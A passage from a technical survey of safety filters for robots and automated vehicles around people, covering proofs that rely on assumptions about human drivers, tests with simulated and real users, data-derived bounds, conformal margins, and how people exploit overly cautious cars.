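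At the junction, the robot starts to cross when the driver is 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. The driver's car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and needs only 12.5 metres to stop, so the driver keeps going at the same speed until they are 20 metres away. The backup set includes braking at only 2 metres per second squared, which would take 25 metres. The state is therefore no longer recoverable, although the driver has done nothing that the assumptions rule out.

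The invariant therefore has to cover drivers who are still able to look after themselves. After every action by the robot, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The driver has a *safe plan*, one that avoids a crash whatever anticipated actions the robot takes.
- The state is recoverable.

Neither condition can hold in a state where the cars have already collided. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe equilibrium, with both cars at rest. The filter passes the robot's first action only if it finds that the resulting state is recoverable. Otherwise it applies the fallback, so the robot stays at rest and the state is still recoverable.

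For the induction step, suppose first that the driver has a safe plan. By the first assumption, the driver chooses such a plan and carries out its first action, which does not cause a crash. If the filter then passes the robot's next proposed action, the new state is recoverable, even if the driver's plan did not allow for that action. If the filter applies the fallback instead, the second assumption guarantees that the driver's plan allowed for it. The rest of that plan is therefore still safe, so the driver still has a safe plan.

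When the driver has no safe plan but the state is recoverable, the driver takes an action from the backup set, by the third assumption. The definition of a recoverable state covers every such action, so there is no crash in this turn. If the filter passes the robot's next action, the new state is again recoverable. If the filter applies the fallback, the robot and the driver have carried out the first turn of an emergency stop that the definition covers. Every possible continuation of that stop ends safely at rest, so the new state is recoverable too.

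Each case leads to one of the two conditions, so the cars never collide. The filter does not have to determine which case applies. That depends on the driver's brakes, intentions and expectations, which the filter cannot measure.

In the first case, safety may depend entirely on the driver. When the robot brakes in the middle of the junction with the driver 20 metres away, the filter's test has failed, and the proof relies on the driver having kept enough distance to stop. The driver must still avoid a crash after the robot has stopped. A collision with a stationary robot counts as a failure here, unlike under passive safety, and the first assumption rules it out.

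### Tests with simulated and real drivers

Inala and colleagues tested the filter in a simulator on three tasks in which the robot and a person compete for the same space. In one, two lanes merge. In another, the cars cross at a junction, and in the third the robot turns left across the person's path. They compared three controllers:

- an aggressive controller that ignored people and drove towards its goal as fast as possible,
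- the same controller with the filter, and
- a model-predictive controller without a filter, which planned ahead on the assumption that people would keep their current velocity, and which had a large penalty for collisions.

The robot's fallback was to brake at 1, in the simulator's units, without steering. The human backup set contained every action that combined braking at 0.5 to 1 with steering up to π/10 (18 degrees) to either side. From the same speed, a driver braking at 0.5 needs twice the robot's distance to stop.

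The simulated people followed a social force model, in which imaginary forces pull each person towards a goal and push them away from the robot, walls and other people. The researchers averaged each of these results over 100 simulations. They then asked 18 people to control the other car from a keyboard. They told the participants to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot.

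| Controller | With simulated people | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, no filter | Very often unsafe; fastest | Often unsafe; fastest |
| Model-predictive | Sometimes unsafe; slowest | Safest of the three; slowest |
| Aggressive with filter | Always safe; slightly slower than without the filter | Somewhat less safe than the model-predictive controller but much faster |

Both versions of the paper describe the filter as ensuring safety for real people, but some of its runs with real users were unsafe. This does not contradict the theorem. The simulator follows known equations of motion, so unless the software had a fault, a crash means the user broke one of the three assumptions. The user may have reacted late, braked too gently, steered too sharply or failed to expect the robot to brake, but the results do not show which.

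Such failures are likely because the researchers tuned the robot's fallback and the human backup set to be as aggressive as possible while still safe with simulated people. This left little margin for users at a keyboard, who have to notice the robot, decide what to do and press a key, whereas a simulated person responds to the forces in every time step.

Even for simulated people, 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is weaker if the researchers used the same runs to choose the settings, because they would have picked settings that happened to produce no crashes.

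The model-predictive controller had no safety proof but was safer with real users than the filter that had one, probably because it did not rely on people braking for it. It planned as if people would keep their current velocity, so it left room for users who reacted late or not at all. That would also explain why it took longer.

The earlier version of the paper suggests that more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers, could ensure safety. The 2021 version claims only that they could improve it further, which is easier to defend because a backup set that fits every driver in a sample can still not fit other drivers. If one driver in 20 has a dangerous habit, a sample of 18 drivers has about a 40% chance of including nobody with that habit.

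The test may also have made people look more dangerous than they are on the road, since the participants were competing with the robot and could not get hurt. In the racing-simulator study, Oh and colleagues noticed that participants often tried to overtake in places where overtaking is discouraged in real racing. Participants in that study first drove for five minutes without the filter, which showed how well each of them drove unassisted. A similar baseline for the other driver in a merging or crossing task would show how often people brake late when no robot is involved.

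### Changing the robot's fallback

Inala and colleagues also tried two other fallbacks with simulated people. In the first test, the robot was on a motorway and a person was joining from a slip road. The robot's fallback was to move to the rightmost lane instead of braking in its own lane. The filtered robot was always safe and reached its goal much faster than the robot using the model-predictive controller.

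The second test dealt with a side effect of relying on other drivers. If the robot starts to cross a junction and the driver approaches without slowing down, the filter may brake while the robot is still in the way. Everyone may be able to stop in time, but the robot then blocks the junction, which is illegal in most places. The researchers therefore marked the junction as a no-stop zone and used a new fallback that kept driving and braked only after the robot had cleared it. Both fallbacks were always safe in the turning task. The original sometimes stopped in the junction, while the new one never did and took only slightly longer to reach the goal.

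A related filter called *gatekeeper* could reduce the need for such special zones. Model predictive shielding tests only a switch to the fallback after the next control step, but gatekeeper tests a range of later switching times. It follows the task policy for as long as switching at one of those times leads to safety. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

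At the junction, gatekeeper could let the robot go if driving across and then braking would be safe, even if stopping halfway would not be. To use this method around people, the designer would also have to assume something about how the other driver behaves while the robot crosses.

### Later work on sharing responsibility

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) develops a related idea for cars that communicate. Its filter checks that all vehicles could brake to a standstill along their routes without touching each other or leaving their lanes. It is a minimal-change filter, whereas model predictive shielding switches to full braking.

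They tested several filters on learned driving policies that caused 1.39 collisions per kilometre when unfiltered. Neither their own filter nor model predictive shielding allowed any collisions in 60 simulated runs, but model predictive shielding switched vehicles to the fallback 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps, compared with 3.3 times for their filter. Filters that imposed a barrier condition only on the next step allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre.

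Xu and colleagues also compared their controlled cars with 1,264 human drivers recorded at a roundabout. They replaced every recorded driver with a controlled car that entered at the same time and followed the same route. The median journey time fell from 12.0 seconds to 10.3, and no cars collided. About 90% of the time saved came before the cars joined the circulating traffic.

The controlled cars had an even chance of entering in front of a circulating car that was 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers had an even chance of entering when the gap was 3.9 seconds. The filter did not include the rule that circulating traffic has right of way, so it allowed any entry after which everyone could still stop. In one case, a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 metres per second to about 3.

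This works if the circulating car is under the same kind of control and has received the other car's route. Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles cooperate and exchange data reliably and without delay, and they exclude periods with pedestrians or other road users they could not control. A human driver with right of way may not expect a car to pull out 1.4 seconds ahead, and may react too late. The results show how much time cars can save by relying on each other to brake, but the study did not test whether human drivers would brake for them.

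In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use driving data to learn how people share responsibility for avoiding a crash in different situations. They build this division of responsibility into a control barrier function, so the robot can rely on others to do their share instead of assuming the worst case. They tested the method on real driving data and propose it for analysing unsafe driving as well as for control.

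*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) comes closer to replacing the backup set that Inala and colleagues chose by hand. It learns from data which actions drivers take to avoid collisions, then computes which states are safe, assuming people keep to those actions. The resulting safety rule is less cautious than other common ones for automated cars. The paper leaves further tests in operating vehicles to later work, along with situations where it is unclear who should give way.

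Inala and colleagues avoided learned models because a driver may react in a way that the data do not contain, and learned sets have the same problem. But a hand-picked set can also be wrong, as the tests with real users showed. A designer can at least learn from data that drivers brake later or more gently than assumed.

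## Testing the assumption about people and revising it in operation

A designer can test an assumption about people before deployment by recording what people do in the situations where the filter will be used and counting how often they do something the assumption rules out. The designer can also use recordings to set the assumption, by taking the most extreme behaviour in each situation as the bound.

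### Taking bounds from recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, worked out numbers for four scenarios from the IEEE standard. They used the uniD dataset, for which a drone filmed a university campus in Aachen for almost three hours and captured 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 other road users, many of them pedestrians. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, looked for road users who were in one of the four scenarios with it, and kept the largest value of each quantity:

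| Quantity | Road user | Cases | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking ahead of the car | Vehicle | 328 | 2.01 m/s² |
| Braking ahead of the car | Cyclist | 132 | 2.46 m/s² |
| Braking ahead of the car | Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 m/s² |
| Speed when crossing the road | Pedestrian | 1,464 | 8.24 m/s |
| Speed when crossing the road | Cyclist | 173 | 13.13 m/s |

The braking bound for vehicles ahead is only a fifth of the 10 m/s² in the German rules, presumably because none of the 328 drivers had to make an emergency stop. With the response time and accelerations from the earlier example, the RSS formula turns this bound into a safe distance of zero at the local speed limit of 50 km/h, whereas a bound of 8 m/s² gives 22.9 metres. The proof behind the formula doesn't apply to the lower bound, because it requires the leader's hardest braking to exceed the follower's 4 m/s².

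The *least* that people will do is even harder to estimate from such data. For vehicles behind the car, the program found a minimum braking rate of 0.0001 m/s², which does not show how hard drivers brake when they must. To learn that, a designer has to pick out the moments when braking was necessary, and three hours of ordinary traffic contain few of them. Some values are also implausible. The program gave cyclists riding beside the car a top sideways speed of zero, although their position in the lane varied by up to 0.66 metres.

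### Testing physical limits

A designer can find out what people are physically able to do by asking them to do it. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, had 38 people punch and swing their arms as fast as possible, since reflex movements near a robot are often fast. They derived limits on the position, speed and acceleration of each joint from motion-capture recordings. These limits determine the region an arm could occupy up to 50 milliseconds later.

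Pereira and Althoff then checked this region against a public database of other people's movements, a test known as conformance checking. All 96 everyday movements, which included construction work and stumbling, stayed inside the region, but a few sports, dance and acrobatic movements did not. When they halved the limits on speed and acceleration, some everyday movements left the region too, so the original limits were not needlessly wide. A prediction based on the ISO standard failed for some movements in every category, including everyday ones. Data cannot settle which movements a filter has to allow for, and Pereira and Althoff leave that choice to legislators and standards committees.

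The recordings may have missed an extreme movement, so Stark, Pereira and Althoff searched for one in a computer model of the arm with 50 muscles (*Reachset Conformance Testing of Human Arms with a Biomechanical Model*). Switching each muscle fully on or off gives about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to simulate. They sorted muscles with similar effects into ten groups, simulated all 1,024 combinations of groups, and then explored movements in which the muscles switch partway through. The only positions they found outside the predicted region had the elbow bent further than is physically possible. In one example it bent over 175 degrees, while healthy men reach about 146. The model allowed this because it ignores collisions between soft tissue.

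A search of this kind is a harder test than a set of recordings because it looks for violations deliberately, while recordings include them only by chance. But it tests only assumptions about what people can physically do, and many filters for cars depend on assumptions about what a driver will choose to do.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose people violate a bound in a fraction p of cases. Then n independent cases contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the designer rules out every p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is

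p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The 96 everyday arm movements are therefore compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%. Showing that violations happen in fewer than one case in a million takes three million clean cases. If the record contains one violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The same limit holds when the bound is the largest value in the data. On average, the next case exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). For the 328 vehicles in the Aachen data, this probability is 0.3% and the 95% limit is 0.9%. For the three pedestrians who walked ahead of a car, the 95% limit is 63%. Even 0.3% is high for a guarantee, because a car that comes up behind 100 vehicles a day would meet one that brakes harder than assumed about every three days, though most of these encounters would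 not end in a crash.

All of this assumes independent cases. Certad and colleagues count each member of a group of pedestrians separately, but people who walk together tend to speed up and slow down together. The problem is worse when a filter makes many predictions a second. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predict a worker's movements from camera images, and each prediction shares 49 of its 50 frames with the next. They therefore replace the number of predictions N by an effective number,

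N_eff = N/(2L), with L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …),

where ρ_k is the correlation between failures k predictions apart. The extra factor of 2 is there because the dataset contains each recording twice, with alternate frames. The longer a failure tends to last, the fewer independent cases the data contain.

This corrects for similar moments but not for similar people. Thumm and colleagues tested their predictions on recordings of a single person. If each person counts as one case, n is 1, and observing no violations would establish only that at most 95% of people violate the bound.

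### Other places, and people who have never met the robot

The calculation applies to new cases only if they come from the same source as the recorded ones. Three hours of recordings from a German campus are weak evidence about a motorway, or about a city where pedestrians cross between moving cars. A bound can also have a low average failure rate but fail nearly every time for one group of people. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is a child chasing a ball, a bound that fails for every such child can still hold in 99.9% of cases.

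Most recordings of people also don't include the robot. For *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), researchers recorded people while the robot was stopped, then simulated how it would have moved under eight control methods. The comparison is fair because every method faces the same human movements. But nobody in the recordings could flinch from a moving arm, or reach past it because they expected it to stop. To test for such reactions, people have to interact with the running robot, as the 18 keyboard users did in the driving example. If the designer later changes the filter in a way that people notice, the earlier results may no longer apply.

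### Updating the prediction as a person moves

A robot can also go on testing its assumption while it works. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, introduced a method that many later filters build on. Their example is a small quadcopter in a room where someone is walking. The robot's model assigns each human action u a score Q(x, u), which is higher the more directly the action leads to the person's presumed goal, and predicts

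P(u | x) ∝ exp(β·Q(x, u)).

When β is large, the person almost certainly takes the best action, and when β = 0, all actions are equally likely. Economists and psychologists usually read β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its model, since a person who walks round a coffee spill missing from that model is still behaving sensibly.

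The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose a step straight ahead scores 0, a step to either side scores −1, and the robot gives β = 5 a probability of 90% and β = 0 the other 10%. It then gives a sideways step a probability of 8%. If the person steps sideways, the probability of β = 0 rises from 10% to 85%, and the probability of another sideways step rises to 57%. Four steps straight ahead bring the probability of β = 0 back below 10%. The actual method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

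The quadcopter follows a plan only if the modelled chance of a collision is 1% or less. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, so the plan does not depend on anyone stepping aside. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities are, even when confidence is at its lowest. With β = 0 and three possible steps, five steps to the left in a row have a probability of only 0.4%. The planner may therefore ignore a place that the person can reach only in this way, even if the person has decided to go there.

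A filter can turn such a prediction into a set of allowed human actions by leaving out those below some probability. With a 5% threshold, the set in the example at first contains only the step ahead, because each sideways step has a probability of 4%. After the surprise, each sideways step has a probability of 28%, and the set contains all three steps. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) lets β take any value between a lower and an upper limit, so that the forward-reachable set changes less abruptly than with a few fixed values. The designer chooses the lower limit according to how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when its model predicts badly.

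### Why narrowing the bound can void the guarantee

These methods let a robot move more freely around predictable people. But a filter that narrows its bound can lose its guarantee of safety at all future times, even if nobody exceeds the bound in force. When the bound widens again, the robot may already be in a state that is safe only under the narrower bound, as in the earlier example of a model that raised its bound from two steps to three. The induction fails because each step of the proof shows only that the next state is safe under the old bound, and the following step needs a state that is safe under the new one.

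To restore the guarantee, the filter may pass an action only if the next state is safe under every bound it could adopt by then. Let θ be the current bound, H_θ(x) the human actions it allows, and Ω̂ a set of pairs (x, θ) that contains no failures. From every pair in Ω̂, the robot needs an action u such that

(f(x, u, h), θ') ∈ Ω̂ for every h in H_θ(x) and every bound θ' that may follow θ.

This is ordinary invariance with the bound as part of the state. For the robot on the line, it gives these least safe gaps:

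| Bound on the person's steps | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| One now, but may rise to two next turn | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Always two | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In the middle row, the robot keeps part of the freedom the narrow bound offers, but it can keep all of it if there is always one turn's notice before the bound rises. That notice gives the robot two turns at one step each, in which it can slow from speed 3 to speed 1, so the smallest safe gaps are the same as in the top row. People's limited acceleration can provide such notice, because someone strolling needs a moment to reach a run. The designer then has to prove a limit on how fast the bound can widen, which is itself an assumption about people that needs testing.

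Extra caution is easier to add and remove, as in the racing filter by Borquez and Fisac, whose proof holds at every level of caution. A designer can treat confidence in a human model the same way, by always using the widest bound in the check and letting low confidence only add to the margin, so the robot never relies on a narrow bound that it may have to give up. Borquez and Fisac point out that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions stop holding, which is a reason not to make the basic check depend on the robot detecting this in time.

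Predictions can still improve the robot's performance under a fixed bound. Pereira and Althoff plan the robot's longer route around the most likely human movement. The robot carries out only the first part of the route, and only if it could stop afterwards before reaching any place the person could occupy. If the prediction is wrong, the robot stops more often, but the guarantee does not change.

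### Setting margins from past errors

Conformal methods turn a record of past prediction errors into a margin, whatever model made the predictions. The designer collects n errors that the model did not train on, sorts them, and uses the one at position

⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error then exceeds the margin with a probability of at most ε. With 99 past errors and ε = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.4 metres, the robot assumes that the person will be within 0.4 metres of the predicted position.

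The argument works for any distribution of errors, as long as they are *exchangeable*, meaning that the past errors and the new one would be equally likely in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it comes after the 95th in at most 5% of cases. But the 5% is an average over everyone, so the margin may hold for nearly all walkers and fail for half of all runners. Guaranteeing a very small risk also takes a lot of data, at least 9,999 past errors for ε = 0.01%.

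Thumm and colleagues use this value of ε for 13 joints of the body at ten moments up to 0.4 seconds ahead. They divide each error by their network's uncertainty estimate, so the margins grow when that estimate is higher. A filter then uses the resulting regions to check whether a robot arm could stop in time. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than one that let the body move at 2 metres per second in any direction. For a person whose recordings they had not used for training or calibration, 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions fell outside the regions, above the limit of 1 in 10,000.

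Each prediction consists of 130 regions, each with a small chance of missing a joint, and the researchers estimate that up to 1.3% of predictions miss at least one. Most misses do no harm because the robot is somewhere else. When the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot, four led to a contact that the filter had not prevented. From this they calculate at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence.

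That confidence applies to test conditions in which the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, to match the ISO assumption, so the figure excludes the fast movements that Pereira and Althoff designed their bounds to cover. Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for certification at the level they aim for, and want to repeat the evaluation with more varied data.

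### A barrier filter with a learned margin

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply the idea to the safety condition itself. An error in predicting a person's position matters only if it makes an unsafe action look safe. Their filter therefore computes a barrier condition from the predicted human action, and the calibration compares its value B̂ with the value B for the action the person really took. With a margin λ, the loss is

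max{0, |B − B̂| − λ},

the amount by which the error exceeds the margin. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss, plus a correction for limited data, below a chosen level α. A small network then learns to predict a suitable λ from the current situation, so the robot keeps more distance when people are harder to predict.

By the theorem, a system in a safe state is still safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − γ if the filter adds a further margin of (α + τ)/γ, where τ measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. The margin follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with an average of at most α + τ exceeds (α + τ)/γ with probability at most γ.

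In one set of simulations, the robot met a person head-on who passed on the left or right at random. In the other, it crossed a crowd whose movements came from a model trained on recordings of pedestrians. These are the results for 100 head-on runs and 500 crowd runs per method:

| Method | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
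| Barrier filter without margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented most collisions and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed the intended 99% safety level and attribute this to errors in the network that predicts λ. Two other reasons are likely. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the further margin in the theorem is at least 1, but the published procedure for running the filter sets only λ. The barrier function also does not depend on the robot's speed, so a fast robot near a person may have no action that satisfies the condition.

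Even a filter that did reach a 99% probability of safety at each step would fall far short of guaranteeing safety for all time. If the robot had an independent 1% risk of leaving the safe set at each of the 80 steps in a head-on run, it would leave the set in 55% of runs.

### When the robot changes what people do

Data from a robot among people are not exchangeable, because each state depends on earlier states and actions. Gonzales and colleagues therefore give more weight to calibration data from later in a run and include τ in the guarantee. They note that τ is hard to compute in practice, but expect it to be small if the data change gradually.

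Installing a filter suddenly changes the data, because its safety margin makes the robot behave differently than it did in the calibration runs. Suppose a delivery robot drives steadily through a doorway during calibration, and 95 of 100 people stop to let it pass. A model that predicts "the person will stop" is wrong 5% of the time. The designer adds a margin for these errors, which makes the robot slow down at the door. When people see it slow down, 40 of 100 walk on. The model is now wrong 40% of the time, which could not have been predicted from the calibration errors.

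The pedestrian recordings that Gonzales and colleagues used contain no robots. Their theory allows for a human model that takes the robot's actions into account, but the model they tested does not. The designer could record people's reactions to the filtered robot and recalibrate, but the new margin would change the robot's behaviour again. Repeating this may lead to a margin that no longer changes, but this is not guaranteed. A limit on how fast a human arm can physically move avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the robot does.

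Another option, adaptive conformal prediction, corrects the margin continuously, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. If a miss adds 19 units and a success removes one, the margin can settle only when about 5% of predictions miss. This works even if people react to the robot, because the rule responds to whatever errors occur. But it controls only the long-run average miss rate, and it widens the margin only after a miss, which could be a collision. It also keeps narrowing the margin while predictions succeed, so the robot may be too close to stop when the next miss widens the margin again.

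## What happens when people break the assumption or adapt to the filter

Suppose the designer has assumed that the person takes at most one step per turn, and the robot on the line is at speed 3 with a gap of 6. That is the smallest safe gap at this speed, so the filter slows the robot to speed 2. If the person then takes two steps, the gap falls to 2, one cell less than the 3 the robot needs at speed 2.

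On the next turn the robot slows to speed 1. If the person stands still, the gap is 1 and the robot is back in the safe set. If the person takes one step, the gap is 0 while the robot is still moving, which is a failure. That step was allowed, but the person had broken the assumption a turn earlier, when the two were still apart.

The proof no longer applies after the first forbidden step, so the outcome depends on the robot's margin before that step and on what the person does next. The margin is the number of cells by which the gap exceeds the smallest safe gap. While the robot brakes, the margin changes by 1 − h each turn, where h is the number of steps the person takes. It shrinks by one cell if the person takes two steps and grows by one if the person stands still. From a gap of 7, the same two steps would have left a gap of 3 at speed 2, which is still safe.

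### What a designer can add

The simplest protection is a margin of spare cells. With one spare cell, the robot can absorb one extra step by the person while it stops. At speed 3, it needs two spare cells to absorb an extra step on each of two turns. This makes the smallest gap 8, the same as if the designer had assumed two steps per turn from the start. So a margin takes up as much room as a wider assumption, but the designer doesn't need to know in advance what will use it up, which could be an extra step, a late sensor reading or a worn brake.

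Brakes stronger than the filter assumes also leave a margin for people who move faster than expected. Ignoring reaction time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second with an assumed braking rate of 2 metres per second squared needs 1.05 metres of clearance from someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second. If it can actually brake at 3 metres per second squared, the same clearance is enough for someone approaching at 2.65 metres per second. Such hard braking is better kept for emergencies. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

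The robot can also detect the violation, but only after it happens. If enough room remains, the filter can then switch to a wider bound without losing its guarantee. At speed 3, for example, switching from a bound of one step per turn to two requires a gap of at least 8.

Outside the maximal safe set, no action is safe against every allowed reply, so a recovery policy has to risk failure. It can choose the action with the highest value V, which is still negative, to keep the worst outcome as mild as possible. Or it can choose the action most likely to avoid failure. On the line, both mean braking. They can differ when a robot is moving too fast to stop and has to pass a person on the left or the right. If the worst case is equally bad on both sides, V does not help the robot choose, but it can still choose to pass on the right if it predicts that the person will probably step left.

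When contact is unavoidable, the aim is to soften the impact. The car that is 30 metres from a stationary queue at 20 metres per second still hits it at 10 metres per second if it brakes fully, but with a quarter of the energy it would have without braking. Swerving might avoid the crash, but if it fails and the car has not braked, the impact is at full speed. If harm is proportional to energy, swerving is better only if it works more than three times in four. A designer has to settle such trade-offs in advance, and the safe set can't be used to settle them because both choices start outside it.

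### Safety that degrades with the size of the violation

Barrier functions can also bring a system back to the safe set if the designer extends α to negative values. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the condition ∇h · f ≥ −α(h) requires h to rise. With α(h) = 2h, a robot that is 0.4 metres too close must at first widen the gap by at least 0.8 metres per second, and after one second it is at most about 5 centimetres too close.

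An ordinary barrier function is guaranteed to keep a system safe only if nothing keeps pushing the system out. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the function gives no bound on how far the system can leave the safe set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives the example of a system that changes at the rate −x + x²u and must keep x at or below 2. Setting u to zero is safe, because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u when x is 2, x starts to grow at a rate of 2 and accelerates without limit.

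*Input-to-state safety* provides such a bound. The system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, consider a system in which the disturbance d adds to the action:

rate of change of x = f(x) + G(x)·(u + d), with ‖d‖ ≤ δ.

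The controller has to meet a stricter barrier condition,

∇h · (f(x) + G(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖∇h · G(x)‖²/ε₀,

where ε₀ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system then never leaves the larger set in which

h(x) ≥ −γ(δ), with γ(δ) = −α⁻¹(−ε₀δ²/4).

To see why, let p = ‖∇h · G(x)‖, which measures how strongly the action affects h. The disturbance can lower the rate of change of h by at most pδ, while the extra term raises it by p²/ε₀. The difference p²/ε₀ − pδ is at least −ε₀δ²/4, so h changes at a rate of at least −α(h) − ε₀δ²/4. At h = −γ(δ) this lower bound is zero, so h cannot fall any further.

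If α(h) = λh, then γ(δ) = ε₀δ²/4λ, so a disturbance twice as large lets the system go four times as far outside the set. The controller does not need to know δ in advance. The guarantee does have conditions:

- The disturbance must be bounded and act through the same channel as the robot's own action.
- The robot must have an action that meets the stricter condition outside the safe set as well as inside it.
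- The rest of the model must be exact, and the controller's action must not jump abruptly from one state to the next.

This scheme can apply to a person who approaches faster than assumed. Suppose a robot sets its speed directly, h is its distance from the person minus 1 metre, and the assumed approach speed is 1.6 metres per second. With α(h) = 2h and ε₀ = 2, the robot may drive towards the person at no more than 2h − 2.1 metres per second, which is 0.5 less than without the extra term. If the person approaches 1 metre per second faster than assumed, the robot may come up to 0.25 metres closer than the required 1 metre. If the person approaches 2 metres per second faster, it may come up to 1 metre closer, so it could touch the person.

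The second condition is hard to meet here because, at 0.25 metres inside the required distance, the robot has to back away at 2.6 metres per second, as fast as the person is approaching. The formula does not apply to a robot that can only brake, so the designer has to rely on spare distance instead. The designer also has to draw the original safe set far enough from failures that the larger set contains none.

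A smaller ε₀ keeps the system closer to the original set but makes the controller more cautious everywhere. Alan and colleagues limit this caution by letting ε₀ grow with h, so that it is strong near the edge of the safe set and fades further inside. They used the method to design a cruise controller for a heavy lorry.

### Why caution can invite aggression

The filter's own behaviour can also lead people to break the assumption, which the discussion so far has left out. If a car always gives way, drivers may learn to cut in front of it, and may come closer than the designer assumed anyone would.

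*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. When a person meets an automated car, each either gives way or pushes on. The payoffs come from a simulation of two cars that meet on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. If both slow down, they pass each other on the paved part. If only the automated car gives way, it has to move onto the gravel to keep its safety distance, and it can only drive very slowly there.

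Zhang and colleagues assume that people learn from their own rewards and ignore the crash risk, since crashes are too rare for a driver to judge that risk from experience. In one version of the simulation, a person who meets a car that gives way scores 96.8 points by pushing on and 65.5 by giving way too. If the cars always give way, pushing on scores higher every time, and the share of people who give way falls to zero. The researchers prove that this happens under three common models of learning and any mixture of them.

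Whether this makes the road more dangerous depends on the type of encounter. The table gives the simulated probability of a crash, along with the kind of situation that each type is meant to represent:

| Type | Typical situation | Both give way | Only one gives way | Neither gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Junction with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% | 0.147% |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | 0.172% |
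| C | Ordinary lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | 0.150% |
| D | Lane change at high speed | 0.057% | 0.044% | 0.077% |

When cars always give way, encounters shift from the "both" column to the "only one" column. This raises the risk by 40% in type A and by about a quarter in type C. In types B and D it lowers the risk because hesitation is dangerous there, and always giving way is the safest of the policies compared.

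Zhang and colleagues propose that cars give way less often while people are aggressive. In type A, people do better by giving way as long as the cars give way in fewer than about 74% of encounters. The proposed policy keeps the cars below that level until people cooperate, then settles at that level. By the paper's figures, the long-run crash risk is then about 0.086%, compared with 0.109% if the cars always give way and about 0.095% if people and cars both give way 74% of the time, the game's mixed equilibrium.

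The model contains no data on real people, and the designer would have to know which type of encounter the car is in. Its cautious car is also not a filter with a proven safe set, since random steering errors can make it crash even when it gives way. If a robust filter's assumption holds, aggressive people can delay the robot but cannot cause a failure. The model is still relevant because people who have learned to take risks may break that assumption more often, and the proof does not cover those cases. Under the proposed remedy, the car ignores its safety distance in about a quarter of type A encounters, so the person in front of it then has no safety guarantee.

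### Evidence from games

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect in an online game. Each of 55 participants met an automated car at a one-lane bridge 20 times and earned more money for crossing quickly. In the control group, the car backed off the bridge whenever the participant drove onto it, even if the car had the right of way. About 85% of participants took advantage of the car at least once, and those in the control group tended to keep doing so once they discovered they could.

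In the other group, if a participant forced the car off the bridge, the car retaliated in the next round by taking the bridge first and holding the participant up for about 18 seconds while sounding its horn. Most participants who had bullied the car stopped after a few rounds. The experiment does not separate the effects of the horn and the delay because they came together, though participants mostly mentioned the delay. Participants had only a few cents at stake and could not get hurt.

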